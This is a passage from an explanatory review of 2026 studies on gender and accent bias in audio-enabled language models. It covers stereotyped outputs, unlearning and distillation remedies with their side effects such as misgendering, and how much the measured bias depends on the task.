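There is little other evidence on accent and gender combined. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) reports low-quality answers in 15 to 33% of cases, depending on accent and gender, but the differences weren't significant. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tests newer commercial models but reports accent and gender separately. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly in a general American accent and 88.1% in a Mandarin one. It recognised women's speaking style more often than men's (71.4% against 65.2%),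 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had a similar gap.

### Training the bias away

In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) reran Holtermann and colleagues' test, in which models choose between paired terms, on 970 of the real recordings. Lauscher worked on both studies, so the rerun isn't fully independent, but two of its three models were new to the test. All three gave stereotyped answers, and Qwen2-Audio's log odds ratio was 0.40, higher than in the earlier study.

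They then tried two remedies. The first used gradient reversal, which FBK had tried in translation, to make the speech encoder unlearn the speaker's gender. The second was distillation, in which a fresh copy of the model learned from the original's answers to general audio tasks and from the gender-unaware model's answers to leading questions such as "What is this speaker doing in a kindergarten?" The aim was a model that can detect the speaker's gender but uses it only when asked about it.

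| Model | Gender recognised, before → after unlearning | Log odds ratio, original | After unlearning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% → 46.0% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% → 54.5% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96.4% → 50.8% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Unlearning reduced the stereotypes in all three models, but their gender recognition scores fell partly because of how they answered, not only because they became worse at recognizing gender. Qwen3-Omni scored 54.5% by answering "female" for 95.5% of the recordings. Nemotron declined to answer more than a third of the time and was right in 81% of the cases it did answer.

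The researchers also removed recordings that contained gendered pronouns, had the models describe each speaker, and counted the pronouns. Before unlearning, the models mostly used the right pronoun, except that Qwen2-Audio avoided pronouns for women. After unlearning, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron misgendered people more often, and Qwen3-Omni used fewer pronouns. The training would therefore count as a success on a stereotype test but as a failure on a misgendering test for two of the three models. Gradient reversal similarly made the forms used for women less accurate in translation.

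Distillation did little to reduce bias in the two newer models. Al Ali and colleagues chose the best of up to 80 saved versions of each model partly by its score on the bias test itself, so a fall from 0.24 to 0.22 may only reflect a lucky choice. Over 80% of the saved versions of those two models were more biased than the originals. The team blames the training data, which rewards short, confident answers and contains stereotypes, such as a female voice being "nurturing".

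### Results that depend on the task

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) show in *VIBE* how much the task alone can change the result. They gave 12 models five open-ended tasks, using recordings of 91 actors saying the same 12 sentences. The gender score is the percentage of answers that would have to change for women's and men's voices to get the same mix. Averaged over the models, it was 14.0 for suggesting hobbies, 12.1 for writing a story about the speaker, 10.6 for profiling a shopper, 6.1 for casting an actor and 1.9 for reviewing a job candidate. The models suggested cooking and yoga more often for women's voices, and hiking and martial arts more often for men's.

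The significance test shuffled whole speakers between the groups, so a few unusual voices couldn't be mistaken for a pattern. The gender difference was significant in all 48 combinations of model and task outside the job reviews, and in 5 of the 12 combinations with job reviews. The accent difference, measured with 406 other speakers, was significant in 19 of 60 combinations. *VIBE* doesn't test accent and gender together, so these are separate effects.

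Three findings are consistent across these studies. First, models that can detect a speaker's gender tend to describe or advise that person in stereotyped ways, in both forced choices and free text. Qwen2-Audio did so in separate experiments by Holtermann, Al Ali and Lin, and Gemini models did so in the two that included them. Second, models in the LLaMA-Omni series hardly react to the voice, both on Choi and colleagues' questions and on Holtermann and colleagues' paired terms. Third, gender effects are small when the model answers questions that have a correct answer or assesses a candidate, and larger when it has to guess what sort of person is talking.

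The test format affects the size of the bias and sometimes whether it appears. Qwen2-Audio scored 38 on stories and 4 on job reviews. Voxtral Small showed no significant effect when it chose between paired terms, but the smaller Voxtral Mini showed one on all five open-ended tasks. The masculine default in LLaMA-Omni mostly faded once the models had a neutral option. The larger order effect for women's voices comes mainly from one model, and the penalty for women with an Eastern European accent comes mainly from one cloned voice.
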